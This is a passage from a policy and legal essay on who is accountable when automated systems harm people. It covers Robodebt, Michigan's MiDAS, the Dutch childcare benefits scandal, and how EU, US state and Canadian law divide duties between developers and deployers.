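The government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled $1.751 billion in debts. The refunds did not compensate people for the years they had gone without the money. A class action led the government to pay a further $112 million in 2022.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, then uncovered evidence that the first settlement had not taken into account. The claimants' lawyers appealed and negotiated another. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists $475 million in compensation, $13.5 million for legal costs and up to $60 million for administration. The Federal Court approved the settlement on 23 June 2026. At the approval hearing, the judge thanked two mothers whose sons had died by suicide after receiving Robodebt notices. According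 to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), about 125,000 of the roughly 450,000 people affected have registered, which makes the average payment about $3,800. Claimants who wanted their losses assessed individually will start being paid in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme stopped averaging.

Holmes found that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and referred several people for further investigation. The Australian Public Service Commission's inquiries, which finished in September 2024, led to several fines and demotions, but nobody lost their job. Some of those involved had already left the public service, and Holmes recommended changing the law so that former employees could also face a disciplinary declaration.

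The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate the six people referred to it. The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals* reports that one reason was that it was unlikely to find significant new evidence. The commission later reversed that decision, questioned all six in private and published its *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* in March 2026. The report names two former officials who engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell deliberately misled Social Services staff in 2015 by telling them that the scheme would not involve averaging, and Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, who had taken the proposal to Cabinet as a minister and later became prime minister. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports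 that the commission blamed shortcomings in the departments for his failure to recognise misleading advice.

Neither Withnell nor Wilson will face prosecution as a result. Their testimony to the anti-corruption commission is not admissible against them in a criminal trial, and the commission saw too little other evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. It had expected to learn little that was new, but it obtained important admissions that prosecutors can't use. Protecting witnesses in this way may bring an inquiry closer to the truth but make punishment less likely.

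### MiDAS and automatic findings of fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. The software compared benefit claims with employers' records and treated a mismatch as possible fraud. Some mismatches came from an error much like Robodebt's. MiDAS could spread a person's earnings over all 13 weeks of a quarter, so someone who earned $3,900 in five weeks of work and claimed benefits for the other eight appeared to have hidden earnings of $300 a week.

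Even a real mismatch doesn't establish fraud, which requires intent. To assess intent, MiDAS sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer checked. If the person didn't answer in time, the software recorded a finding of fraud, and in many cases no official looked at it. The agency then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, so an alleged overpayment of $1,000 could become a $5,000 bill before interest. It collected by taking wages and tax refunds.

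The commonly quoted 93% error rate comes from a state review of 22,427 fraud findings that the software made alone, so it doesn't describe all of MiDAS's work. A fuller review in 2017 reversed 85% of 40,195 software-only findings and 44% of another 22,589 in which staff played some part. Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the gap between 85% and 44% doesn't measure how much they helped. A reversal meant only that the evidence didn't support fraud, and some people whose findings were reversed may still have been overpaid through an honest mistake.

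The agency could have discovered the problem within weeks. If officials had checked 20 random computer-only findings, about 17 would probably have been wrong, even at the lower error rate of 85%. The agency kept issuing computer-only findings until August 2015, by which time claimants had sued. Michigan refunded about $21 million and replaced the agency's director. In 2022 it agreed to pay another $20 million to settle *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, a class action filed in 2015. Much of the delay came from preliminary disputes, including whether people could claim damages from the state for this kind of constitutional violation. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that they could.

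In a separate federal case, *Cahoo v. SAS*, claimants sued agency officials personally, along with three contractors. Fast Enterprises had built the system, SAS had supplied fraud-detection software and CSG Government Solutions had helped manage the project. The officials invoked qualified immunity, which protects public employees from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right. In 2019 a federal appeals court denied them immunity from the claim that the agency had taken people's property without due process. The right to proper notice and a chance to respond was well established long before MiDAS, and it still applied when software made the decision. The ruling allowed the claim to continue but did not decide whether any official was liable.

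### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 the Dutch tax administration used a risk-classification model, trained on past applications, to choose which applications for childcare benefit to check. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this unlawful and discriminatory, since a parent did not have to be Dutch to qualify, and it later fined the tax administration €2.75 million.

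Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the official checking a case received the file but no information about why the model had given it a high score. Without that information, an official can look for mistakes in the application but can't tell whether the file was selected because of the parent's nationality. If officials mostly check people with high scores, they will also find most errors among those people, which can make the model look better than it is.

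The model decided only whom to check. What ruined many families was the recovery rule, under which a parent who couldn't document part of the year's childcare costs could have to repay the whole year's benefit. Suppose a biased model selects 300 parents who have each received €10,000 and made a mistake worth €500, and an unbiased one would have selected 200 of them:

| | Repay everything | Repay only the mistake |
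|---|---|---|
| Biased model | €3,000,000 | €150,000 |
| Unbiased model | €2,000,000 | €100,000 |

In this invented example, removing the bias cuts the bill by a third, while changing the recovery rule cuts it by 95%, so retraining the model could not have repaired the larger harm. The bias would still be wrong under the milder rule, because some parents would face a check due to their nationality.

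The model played no part in many victims' cases. A fraud team investigated whole childminding agencies and stopped the benefits of all their clients, sometimes hundreds of families at once. The tax administration also labelled many parents as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence, which barred them from ordinary payment plans. Until October 2019, the Council of State, the country's highest court for such disputes, accepted that the law required full repayment.

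An internal legal adviser, Sandra Palmen, wrote in March 2017 that the treatment of one group of parents was unlawful and that they should be compensated. Her superiors did not act on her advice. The National Ombudsman published a critical report that August. In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice. The government resigned the following month, though Mark Rutte stayed on as prime minister after the next election. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax administration. The state offered at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, and has since recognised more than 40,000.

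| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system did | Calculated debts from averaged income | Found fraud from mismatched records and unanswered questions | Scored applications so that officials could choose which to check |
| Where the fault lay | A written rule that broke the law | Written rules that treated a mismatch and silence as intent | A discriminatory input variable, and above all the recovery rules |
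| When someone could have found it | Before launch, and lawyers did | Within weeks, from a small sample | Before launch for nationality, and from the first full repayment demand for the recovery rules |
| Who received warnings | Both departments, ministers and the Ombudsman | The agency, through appeals and lawsuits | Senior tax officials and ministers |
| Who paid | The federal government | The state of Michigan | The Dutch state |
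| Who faced consequences | Several officials, with fines, demotions or corruption findings | The agency's director, who lost the post | Ministers, who resigned |

### Why readable rules were not enough

Anyone who understood Robodebt's averaging rule could use a payslip and a calculator to show that it was wrong. Because the rule was easy to understand, the lawyers and tribunal members who opposed the scheme could explain the error without a technical expert, but the department did not stop. The original budget measures were supposed to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt, so officials had a strong reason not to accept the objection.

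The Ombudsman's mistake also shows that a reviewer can read a rule correctly and still miss what is wrong with it. The software followed its written rules, but those rules conflicted with the Social Security Act. To spot the conflict, a reviewer needs to know the relevant law and get honest answers about earlier legal advice. Holmes recommended publishing the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts could examine them, and giving a public body the power to audit them. Publication would have made Robodebt's method harder to deny. In Michigan, it might have revealed how MiDAS treated a failure to respond, but only checking real cases, as Amsterdam did before it abandoned Smart Check, would have revealed the error rate.

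### Many hands, the responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

Helen Nissenbaum's *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) describes the problem of "many hands". People usually blame someone for a harm if that person helped cause it and was at fault. When a large organisation builds a system, each person may contribute so little, or know so little of the whole, that nobody seems to meet both conditions, even though the harm was avoidable.

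Robodebt partly fits this description. Ministers relied on the Ombudsman's report, the Ombudsman relied on assurances from Social Services, and Withnell may have relied on two colleagues who thought the scheme needed no new law. Holmes did not find it credible that anyone closely involved had believed legislation was no longer needed, but the anti-corruption commission thought Withnell might have believed it.

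But investigators could still establish who had misled whom, though the number of people involved made responsibility slow and expensive to trace. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme relied heavily on emails and briefing papers because direct evidence was scarce. If the departments had kept poorer records, Nissenbaum's description might have fitted much better.

Andreas Matthias argues in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that it is fair to hold people responsible for a machine only if they can know and control what it will do. The behaviour of a learning machine depends on what it has learned, so its maker and operator may both be unable to predict it. In that case, he concludes, nobody can justly be held responsible for what it does.

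There was no such gap in Robodebt or MiDAS, because officials had specified the rules and could have predicted the results. The Dutch model is a better test of Matthias's argument, because perhaps nobody could have said why it scored one parent higher than another. But people chose to include nationality, send officials the scores without reasons and demand full repayment for small mistakes, and none of these choices depended on predicting the model's behaviour. Matthias's argument is stronger when a model learns something its developers had no reason to suspect, as the pneumonia network probably did with chest pain. Even then, someone decides how much to test the model before using it on people.

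In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people who barely control a machine can take the blame for its accidents, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. She compares them to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The Dutch officials who reviewed high-scoring files risked taking the blame in this way, because they formally made the decision but lacked the information to question the score.

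In these three cases, though, the most visible consequences fell on ministers and senior officials, not on the staff who handled the files. This is evidence that Elish's pattern isn't inevitable, but all three failures were large enough to lead to court cases or public inquiries. An agency can more easily blame the official who signed the letter when only one family complains.

Recipients bore most of the harm. Robodebt required them to disprove a debt, and MiDAS treated their silence as evidence of fraud. Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone doesn't quite cover them because it concerns operators, but the effect was similar because the agencies' mistakes were first recorded as the recipients' own.

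## How the law divides duties between developers and deployers

In all three benefit scandals, officials had chosen the rules that caused most of the harm. Newer laws are often designed for a different situation, where one organisation builds a model and another uses it. They specify in advance which of the two must test the model, keep records, watch for errors and fix them. Separate laws usually determine who compensates the person harmed.

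Suppose a software firm sells an agency a benefits model that adds 0.08 to the score of anyone with a foreign surname, and the agency suspends payments to everyone the model flags.

### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems. These include systems that public authorities use to evaluate who qualifies for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The invented model should count as one because a flag stops people's payments. A model that only selects files for an official to check, like the Dutch one, is harder to classify, since its developer could argue that it doesn't evaluate anyone's eligibility.

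The developer, which the Act calls the provider, must meet most of its duties before the sale. It must identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, examine the training data for bias, document the design and write instructions for deployers. It must also design the system so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits and override its output. The bias check is the duty most likely to expose the surname fault, provided someone thinks to compare files that differ only in the surname.

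The system also has to log events automatically. The Act gives the purposes of the logs, such as detecting risks, but has no detailed list of what a benefits model must record. A log could therefore show the day the model scored a claim but not the inputs it used, and nobody could rerun the case. An agency that buys a model should use the contract to require the developer to store the inputs, score and model version.

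If the developer later has reason to think the model breaks the Act's requirements, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell the deployers. If the fault endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the developer must also investigate the cause with any deployer that reported the fault, and inform the national authority.

The agency must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the training and authority for it. It must make sure the data it feeds into the model are relevant and representative, monitor the results, keep the logs for at least six months and tell people that a model helps decide their cases. If it has reason to think the model endangers people's rights, it must suspend use of the model and inform the developer and the authority. A public body must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before it first uses the model. The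 assessment covers who will be affected, how they might be harmed, who will oversee the model and how people can complain. The Act doesn't expressly require the agency to test the model on its own past cases, although Amsterdam found the bias in its model that way.

These duties mainly concern the system and its future use. Neither the developer's duty to correct the model nor the agency's duty to suspend it requires reopening old decisions, so whether they are reopened depends on national administrative law. Six months may also be too short a time to keep logs, since Robodebt's victims were still disputing debts years after the first notices.

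Agencies that want to check for bias have often lacked data on ethnicity, because data protection law restricts its use. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, lets deployers process such data to detect and correct bias, as only developers of high-risk systems could before. Deployers may do this only exceptionally, where strictly necessary and with safeguards. The amendment cites risk-scoring tools for public permits and licences as an example of where bias can arise.

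### What doesn't apply yet

An agency can already use the permission on sensitive data, but the high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to start for benefits models on 2 August 2026. The EU published the Omnibus, which delayed them, on 24 July, and it entered into force three days later, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The European Parliament and Council say the delay was needed mainly because the technical standards and the national bodies that would supervise the Act were late. The European Commission had proposed to start the duties when the standards were ready, but lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, as the Brussels think tank CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains.

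| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, bans on certain practices and a duty to support staff's understanding of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, including public benefits |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |
| August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems that public authorities use |

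The last row, from the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), matters most for agencies that already use a model. A system in use before December 2027 doesn't have to meet the high-risk duties until 2030, unless its design changes significantly after the 2027 date. This exception could discourage repairs. An agency that discovers the surname fault in 2028 might prefer a filter to thorough retraining if its lawyers think retraining would end the grace period.

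Until then, people have to rely on older laws. Data protection law was enough for the Dutch authority to fine the tax administration over its use of nationality.

### When the agency becomes the provider

Suppose the agency gets tired of waiting for the developer, corrects the labels on its own files and retrains the model. It may then take over the developer's legal duties. The amended text, which the European Commission's *Article 25* reproduces, lists three ways for this to happen. An agency becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, makes a "substantial modification" to one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. An agency that has a general-purpose chatbot score benefit claims would probably fall into the last group. (A city that develops a model for its own use, as Amsterdam did, is the provider from the start.)

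A modification is substantial if the developer did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either changes the system's purpose or affects its compliance with the high-risk requirements. Moving the threshold within a range that the instructions allow shouldn't count. Retraining that the developer described and assessed in advance shouldn't count either. This exception resembles the change plans that the FDA authorises for medical devices. Retraining on relabelled files that the developer never saw is much more likely to count. On a literal reading, even a change that makes the model fairer could be substantial, because the test covers any effect on compliance, including an improvement. CERRE reports that the EU's AI Office is preparing guidelines on this.

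Once the agency becomes the provider, it replaces the original developer in that role, at least for that version. The agency has to assess the retrained model, document it and correct later faults. The developer must still cooperate, which under the Omnibus includes providing technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original training data and earlier checkpoints aren't listed, and without them the agency may be unable to trace a fault to its source. A developer can avoid the duty to help by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

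This seems a reasonable way to stop an agency from altering a model and then blaming its maker, but it makes the agency responsible for weights it only partly changed. An agency that finds the surname fault would usually do better to send the developer its evidence and relabelled files, and suspend the flags while the developer retrains the model.

### Suing over a defective product

The AI Act gives no right to compensation to the woman whose payments stopped. The EU's new Product Liability Directive might seem to help, because it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have to write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that go on sale or into service after that date. A manufacturer can be liable without having been careless, but the claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused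 it.

The directive makes all of this easier to prove for complex software. If the claimant presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose what it knows, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume a defect if the manufacturer doesn't comply, if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned. The directive's introduction gives missing legally required logging as an example of such a breach, so the AI Act's logging duty could help claimants once it applies. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only need to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

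A manufacturer is also responsible for updates under its control, and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. If an update introduces a fault, the manufacturer can't avoid liability by showing that the original version was sound. As under the AI Act, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and puts it into service takes the manufacturer's place.

But the directive covers only certain kinds of damage: death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. Suppose the woman lost €3,000 in benefits and needed €2,000 of treatment for depression caused by the suspension. She could claim the €2,000 from the developer if she could prove the link, but not the €3,000, because that is a purely financial loss. The directive doesn't cover discrimination alone either, so it offers the least help with the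 most common harms of a faulty benefits model.

National laws can do little to change this, since the directive generally bars countries from setting stricter or more lenient rules within its scope. Countries can still offer compensation under other laws, and a claimant who wants her lost benefits will normally have to use those. The agency isn't liable under the directive merely for using the model, so a challenge to its decision also depends on national law. The Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have helped people prove fault, but withdrew it in 2025.

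### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed the first broad US state law on AI decisions in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) describes the pressure on the state, including a federal executive order criticizing the law and a lawsuit challenging it as unconstitutional. A court put enforcement on hold because a replacement was likely. The old law required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and deployers to carry out annual impact assessments. The new law drops both requirements, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

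The duties that remain in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* mostly concern information and apply to decisions from 1 January 2027. Developers must tell deployers the system's purpose, the kinds of data used to train it and its known limits, and notify them of any update likely to affect its results. Both must keep records for three years. The law gives version numbers and lists of changes as examples for deployers, which would help anyone trying to reconstruct a decision.

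Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, the deployer has to tell the person in plain language what part the system played and how to find out its name, version and data sources. The person can have factual errors corrected and ask for a human review. The reviewer must look at the original evidence, know the main factors behind the output and have the authority to change the decision. The Dutch officials who received high-scoring files without reasons would not have met that standard. However, the deployer only has to offer a review as far as is "commercially reasonable". The right to correction also doesn't cover predictions or scores, so the woman could correct a doubled wage record but couldn't use this right to remove the 0.08.

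She might have no rights under this law. It covers decisions about public benefits but excludes activities related to fraud-prevention technology, and a developer would surely argue that the exclusion covers a model that flags suspicious claims. The law also defines a deployer as a person "doing business in Colorado", and it isn't clear that a state agency fits. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually allow 60 days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed, before taking action.

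Section 6-1-1707 deals with discrimination lawsuits under existing state laws. The court has to decide how much of the fault belongs to the developer and how much to the deployer. A developer is liable only if the system materially influenced the decision and the deployer used it in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. Neither is liable for the other's share unless existing law already makes them liable for it.

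Suppose a court awards the woman $10,000 and finds the developer 70% at fault and the deployer 30%. If each owes only its own share and the developer is bankrupt, she gets only $3,000. Under joint and several liability, she could collect the full $10,000 from the deployer, which would then have to try to recover $7,000 from the developer.

How fault is divided will often depend on the kind of tracing engineers do. Much of the fault is the agency's if its own mislabelled files caused the model to count foreign surnames against people, but more of it is the developer's if the developer chose to include surnames and never tested their effect. A retraining experiment could help a court decide, but few claimants could pay for one.

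The section also voids contract terms that make one side pay for the other's discrimination. Without this rule, a large developer could require every agency to cover the developer's legal costs, which would give the developer less reason to look for faults. Both sides can still buy insurance.

### Canada's rules for agencies

Canada's federal government regulates its own agencies through the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, an internal policy of the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees public administration. The directive took effect in 2019 and applies to simple rule-based programs as well as machine-learning models, so it would cover a Canadian federal scheme like Robodebt.

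Before launch, the department has to complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that assigns the system a level from I to IV. Level I is for decisions with small, brief and reversible effects, and level IV is for those with very serious and irreversible ones. At levels III and IV, a human has to make the final decision. The department must also test the data for bias, monitor results, explain decisions and tell people how to challenge them. A senior official is responsible for all this. If the department buys commercial software, it has to keep the right to access and test it, for instance in an audit or a court case.

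That last requirement is a good solution for an agency that can't examine its own model, and it makes clear who has to act first when something goes wrong. The weakness is enforcement, because the government oversees its own compliance. The directive also doesn't bind provinces or cities or create a separate right to compensation.

### Orders to correct or delete a model

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people have inaccurate personal data corrected. This is straightforward for a benefits agency, which corrects the wage record in its database and, where feasible, tells everyone who received the wrong figure. But nobody has settled what a correction would involve for a language model.

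In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority that ChatGPT kept giving the wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could block information about the person but couldn't correct the date alone. In March 2025 noyb complained in Norway on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT had falsely described as convicted of murdering two of his children. ChatGPT's account did get his home town and number of children right.

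By mid-2025, neither complaint had led to a public decision about correcting the model. ChatGPT had stopped repeating the story about Holmen after OpenAI let it search the web, but noyb argued that the false information could still be in the model. Such information can remain even after a weight edit. A regulator could accept a filter as a correction, which is what OpenAI used for Brian Hood, or it could require OpenAI to change the weights, though nobody could easily prove that OpenAI had complied.

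The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered companies to delete models. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo app maker that had misled users about its facial recognition technology, to delete the models it built from their photos. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to a similar settlement and a $1.5 million penalty over children's data from a diet app. Both cases were about how the companies got or kept the data, not about wrong decisions by the models.

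Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, is a closer comparison. Its facial recognition system wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters, and staff followed, searched or publicly accused some of them. A settlement the FTC announced in December 2023 required Rite Aid to delete the images and any models developed from them, and banned it from using facial recognition for security for five years. Deletion is easier to define than correction, and it removes any advantage a company gained from misusing data. But the settlement included no payments to the people staff had accused. Deleting a benefits model too early could also destroy evidence the agency needs to find its victims, so a regulator should have the agency keep a sealed copy until it has reopened their cases.

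### Who should pay

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, argues that liability should depend on the human choices made at every stage of a system's life. People choose what the model optimises, select the data, decide where to use the model, and have to watch for harm afterwards. A court can trace these choices and divide liability according to how specific each one was and how foreseeable the harm was. On this view, an unpredictable output doesn't create the responsibility gap that Matthias described.

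This argument convincingly answers the claim that nobody is responsible, but it is less help in deciding how much each person owes. Every product results from human choices, so liability has to depend mainly on what was foreseeable, and people will disagree about what a developer should have foreseen. Hilbert accepts that dividing liability among many contributors and proving fault inside an opaque model are still unsolved problems. The case law is also less settled than he suggests. He writes that the court in *Mobley v. Workday* held a company liable for its hiring software, but the 2024 ruling concerned the software's supplier and, like the one in *Cahoo v. SAS*, only allowed the claim to continue.

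Holding the developer liable makes sense because it has the training data and the weights, and one repair protects people dealing with every agency that uses the model. But the agency chooses the threshold, keeps the case files and decides what happens after a flag, such as whether to suspend payments or, as in the Dutch case, demand full repayment. If only the agency is liable, though, the developer has less reason to look for hidden faults, and the agency pays for errors it had no way to find.

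Holding both the developer and the deployer liable for the whole loss protects the claimant if one of them can't pay. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence for this from an experiment with 199 American adults acting as jurors. Each read two of four invented cases in which a generative AI system had contributed to a harm, such as deleting business data. They divided the fault among the victim, the company that offered the system, the person who used it and the AI system. About 36% put some blame on the AI in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI system can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the blame again.

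Three participants who had started with the same answer ended up with different ones:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer, participant A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second answer, participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second answer, participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Participant A moved all the AI's blame to the company. Participant B increased everyone else's share in proportion, and participant C gave the company less blame than before. Of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, 71 (73%) moved some of its share to the victim or the user. That count includes people like B, who kept the same proportions. Only 26 of 95 answers (27%) gave the victim or user more than a proportional share of the AI's blame.

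Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users who fail to take reasonable care with generative AI. One objection is that jurors might invent fault in a rich company so that the victim gets paid. An experiment found little sign of this. When participants learned about rules under which a small change in fault has a large effect on the payout, their final findings moved about 4 percentage points in the victim's favour.

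The study didn't test how people divide blame between a developer and a separate deployer, which the researchers regard as mainly a matter for contracts between companies. In a benefits case, the agency's role would be closest to that of the study's user, but the agency has far more money than most users and may be richer than the developer. The participants also answered online without hearing lawyers or discussing the case, whereas judges or tribunals decide many benefit disputes. The finding that people can shift blame to the victim may matter more in a benefits case. If the woman had missed a letter asking for documents, some people might blame her for part of what the model did, and joint liability wouldn't restore the compensation she lost because of that blame.

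For public benefits, it is probably fairest to let the person claim her whole loss from the agency, and then let the agency recover the developer's share. The agency made the decision, holds the records and is unlikely to go bankrupt. A claimant shouldn't have to find out whether a bad label or a bad choice of input variable caused her loss before anyone pays her. The agency can investigate that with the developer, but only if its contract gives it access to the model's versions, test results and training records.

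## What judges must do when they review or use automated decisions

If the agency refuses to restore the woman's payments, she can ask a court or tribunal to review the decision. The judge must then decide whether the agency acted lawfully, usually without being able to examine the model. Judges also use such software, for example when they consult a risk score before choosing a sentence or use a chatbot to help draft a ruling. Someone else may then need to check the judge's reliance on it.

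### A score that teachers could not check

Between 2011 and 2015, Houston's school district rated many of its teachers with EVAAS, a statistical model owned by SAS, one of the contractors in the MiDAS lawsuit. EVAAS compared the growth in pupils' test scores with the state average. The district divided each teacher's result by its standard error, a measure of how much the result could vary by chance, and rated anyone below −2 "well below" expectations. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

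The teachers' union sued, and in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas considered whether a teacher could find a mistake in her own score. She couldn't, because SAS kept its code secret even from the district, which never checked the scores. The union's expert had far more access than any teacher and still couldn't reproduce the scores.

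A teacher's score also depended on other people's data. In a simplified example, suppose her pupils gained 4 points, the average gain was 5 and the standard error was 0.49:

(4 − 5) ÷ 0.49 = −2.04

If correcting errors in other pupils' records lowered the average to 4.97, her result would be −1.98 and her rating would rise to "below". The district admitted that to correct one teacher's data it would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which could change everyone else's ratings.

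Smith relied on an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests after their urine samples had been destroyed. An appeals court had held that the controllers should have had the chance to get their own tests of the samples, and Smith thought that teachers needed a similar chance to check their scores. He did not order SAS to reveal its secrets. He wrote that if a secret score can't be reconciled with a fair hearing, the remedy is to overturn the policy of using it.

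However, he rejected the claim that the scores were too unreliable to use at all, because the US Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". His reasoning therefore protects a teacher whose score is miscalculated, but not one whose correctly calculated score is a poor measure of her teaching. The surname fault in the benefits model is the second kind of problem, since the software correctly calculates a score that includes the extra 0.08. In October 2017 the Houston district settled the case before trial, agreeing to restrict its use of such scores and paying $237,000 in legal costs, according to the teachers' union AFT.

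### Explaining one person's result

In June 2018, France's Constitutional Council reviewed a law that allowed agencies to make decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. Opponents argued that if software could rewrite its own rules, an agency wouldn't know which rules the software had applied in a case. The Council upheld the law because of its safeguards. An agency must tell people that it used an algorithm and, if they ask, explain the algorithm's main features. If doing so would reveal a protected secret, the agency can't rely on the algorithm alone. It also can't use an algorithm alone to decide appeals made to it.

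The Council also held that the agency must understand the system well enough to explain to the person, in detail and in a form she can follow, how it was applied to her. An algorithm that revises its own rules without the agency's control and approval can't be the sole basis for a decision. Some learned models can still meet these requirements. The weights of a scoring formula stay fixed until someone installs a new version, and an official can show how many points each input added. An agency could also approve each version of a large neural network, but it would struggle to explain in detail how the network was applied to a particular person.

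The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) has reached its position through data protection law. The GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing and gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. In the past, a bank that refused a loan could say it didn't know how a credit agency had calculated the applicant's score, while the agency could say it hadn't made the decision. The court closed this gap in its 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that calculating a score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to give someone a contract.

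That ruling left open how much the person could find out. In the next case, an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025). The operator had relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the court's press release, CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must allow the customer to understand and challenge the decision, which a complicated formula would not do. The company has to describe how it used her data to reach the result, and it may be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result.

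A counterfactual explanation tells the customer what change in their data would have led to a different decision. Several such explanations can be true at once, so the company can choose the least embarrassing one. The court's approach to trade secrets offers some protection against this, because a company that wants to withhold information must show it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. A judge who has both the explanation and the underlying calculation can check whether they match.

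### Looking for bias before anyone has proved it

Between 2017 and 2019, South Wales Police used facial recognition at about 50 public events. The software compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist and alerted an officer to possible matches. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged this in court and lost, but the Court of Appeal upheld three of his five grounds in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020). The court found that the rules gave officers too much freedom to choose where to use the system and whom to put on the watchlist, and that the police's privacy assessment was deficient. It also found that the police had breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how a policy might affect people of different races and sexes.

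The lower court thought the lack of clear evidence that the software was biased was a good reason to reject the equality claim. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because the equality duty exists to make public bodies find out whether such bias exists. The police had to take reasonable steps to investigate and couldn't leave this to their supplier.

A police officer had tried to answer the concern by reviewing 290 alerts, 208 of which were false. White northern Europeans made up 98.5% of the false alerts and 98% of the correct ones, so he saw no bias. But nobody knew how many people of each group had walked past the cameras. The percentages imply about 205 false alerts for white northern Europeans and three for everyone else. Suppose the cameras scanned 100,000 white northern Europeans:

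| Other people scanned | False alerts, white northern Europeans | False alerts, others |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 5,000 | 0.2% | 0.06% |

The same 208 alerts could therefore have come from software that was biased against minorities or against white people. The police could not recover the missing numbers because the system immediately deleted faces that didn't match in order to protect privacy. They would have needed a separate test on pictures of people whose identity and group they knew.

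Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, see the case as about who must test an algorithm and prove that it discriminates. Under the ruling, a British claimant in the woman's position could win on this point by showing that the agency never made reasonable enquiries, without having to prove that the model adds 0.08 for a foreign surname. But Bridges obtained only a declaration that the police had acted unlawfully, and a similar declaration would not by itself restore her payments. The duty also concerns process, so an agency could satisfy it by testing its model properly and still have a biased model. The claimant would then need other discrimination law.

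### South Africa's social grant

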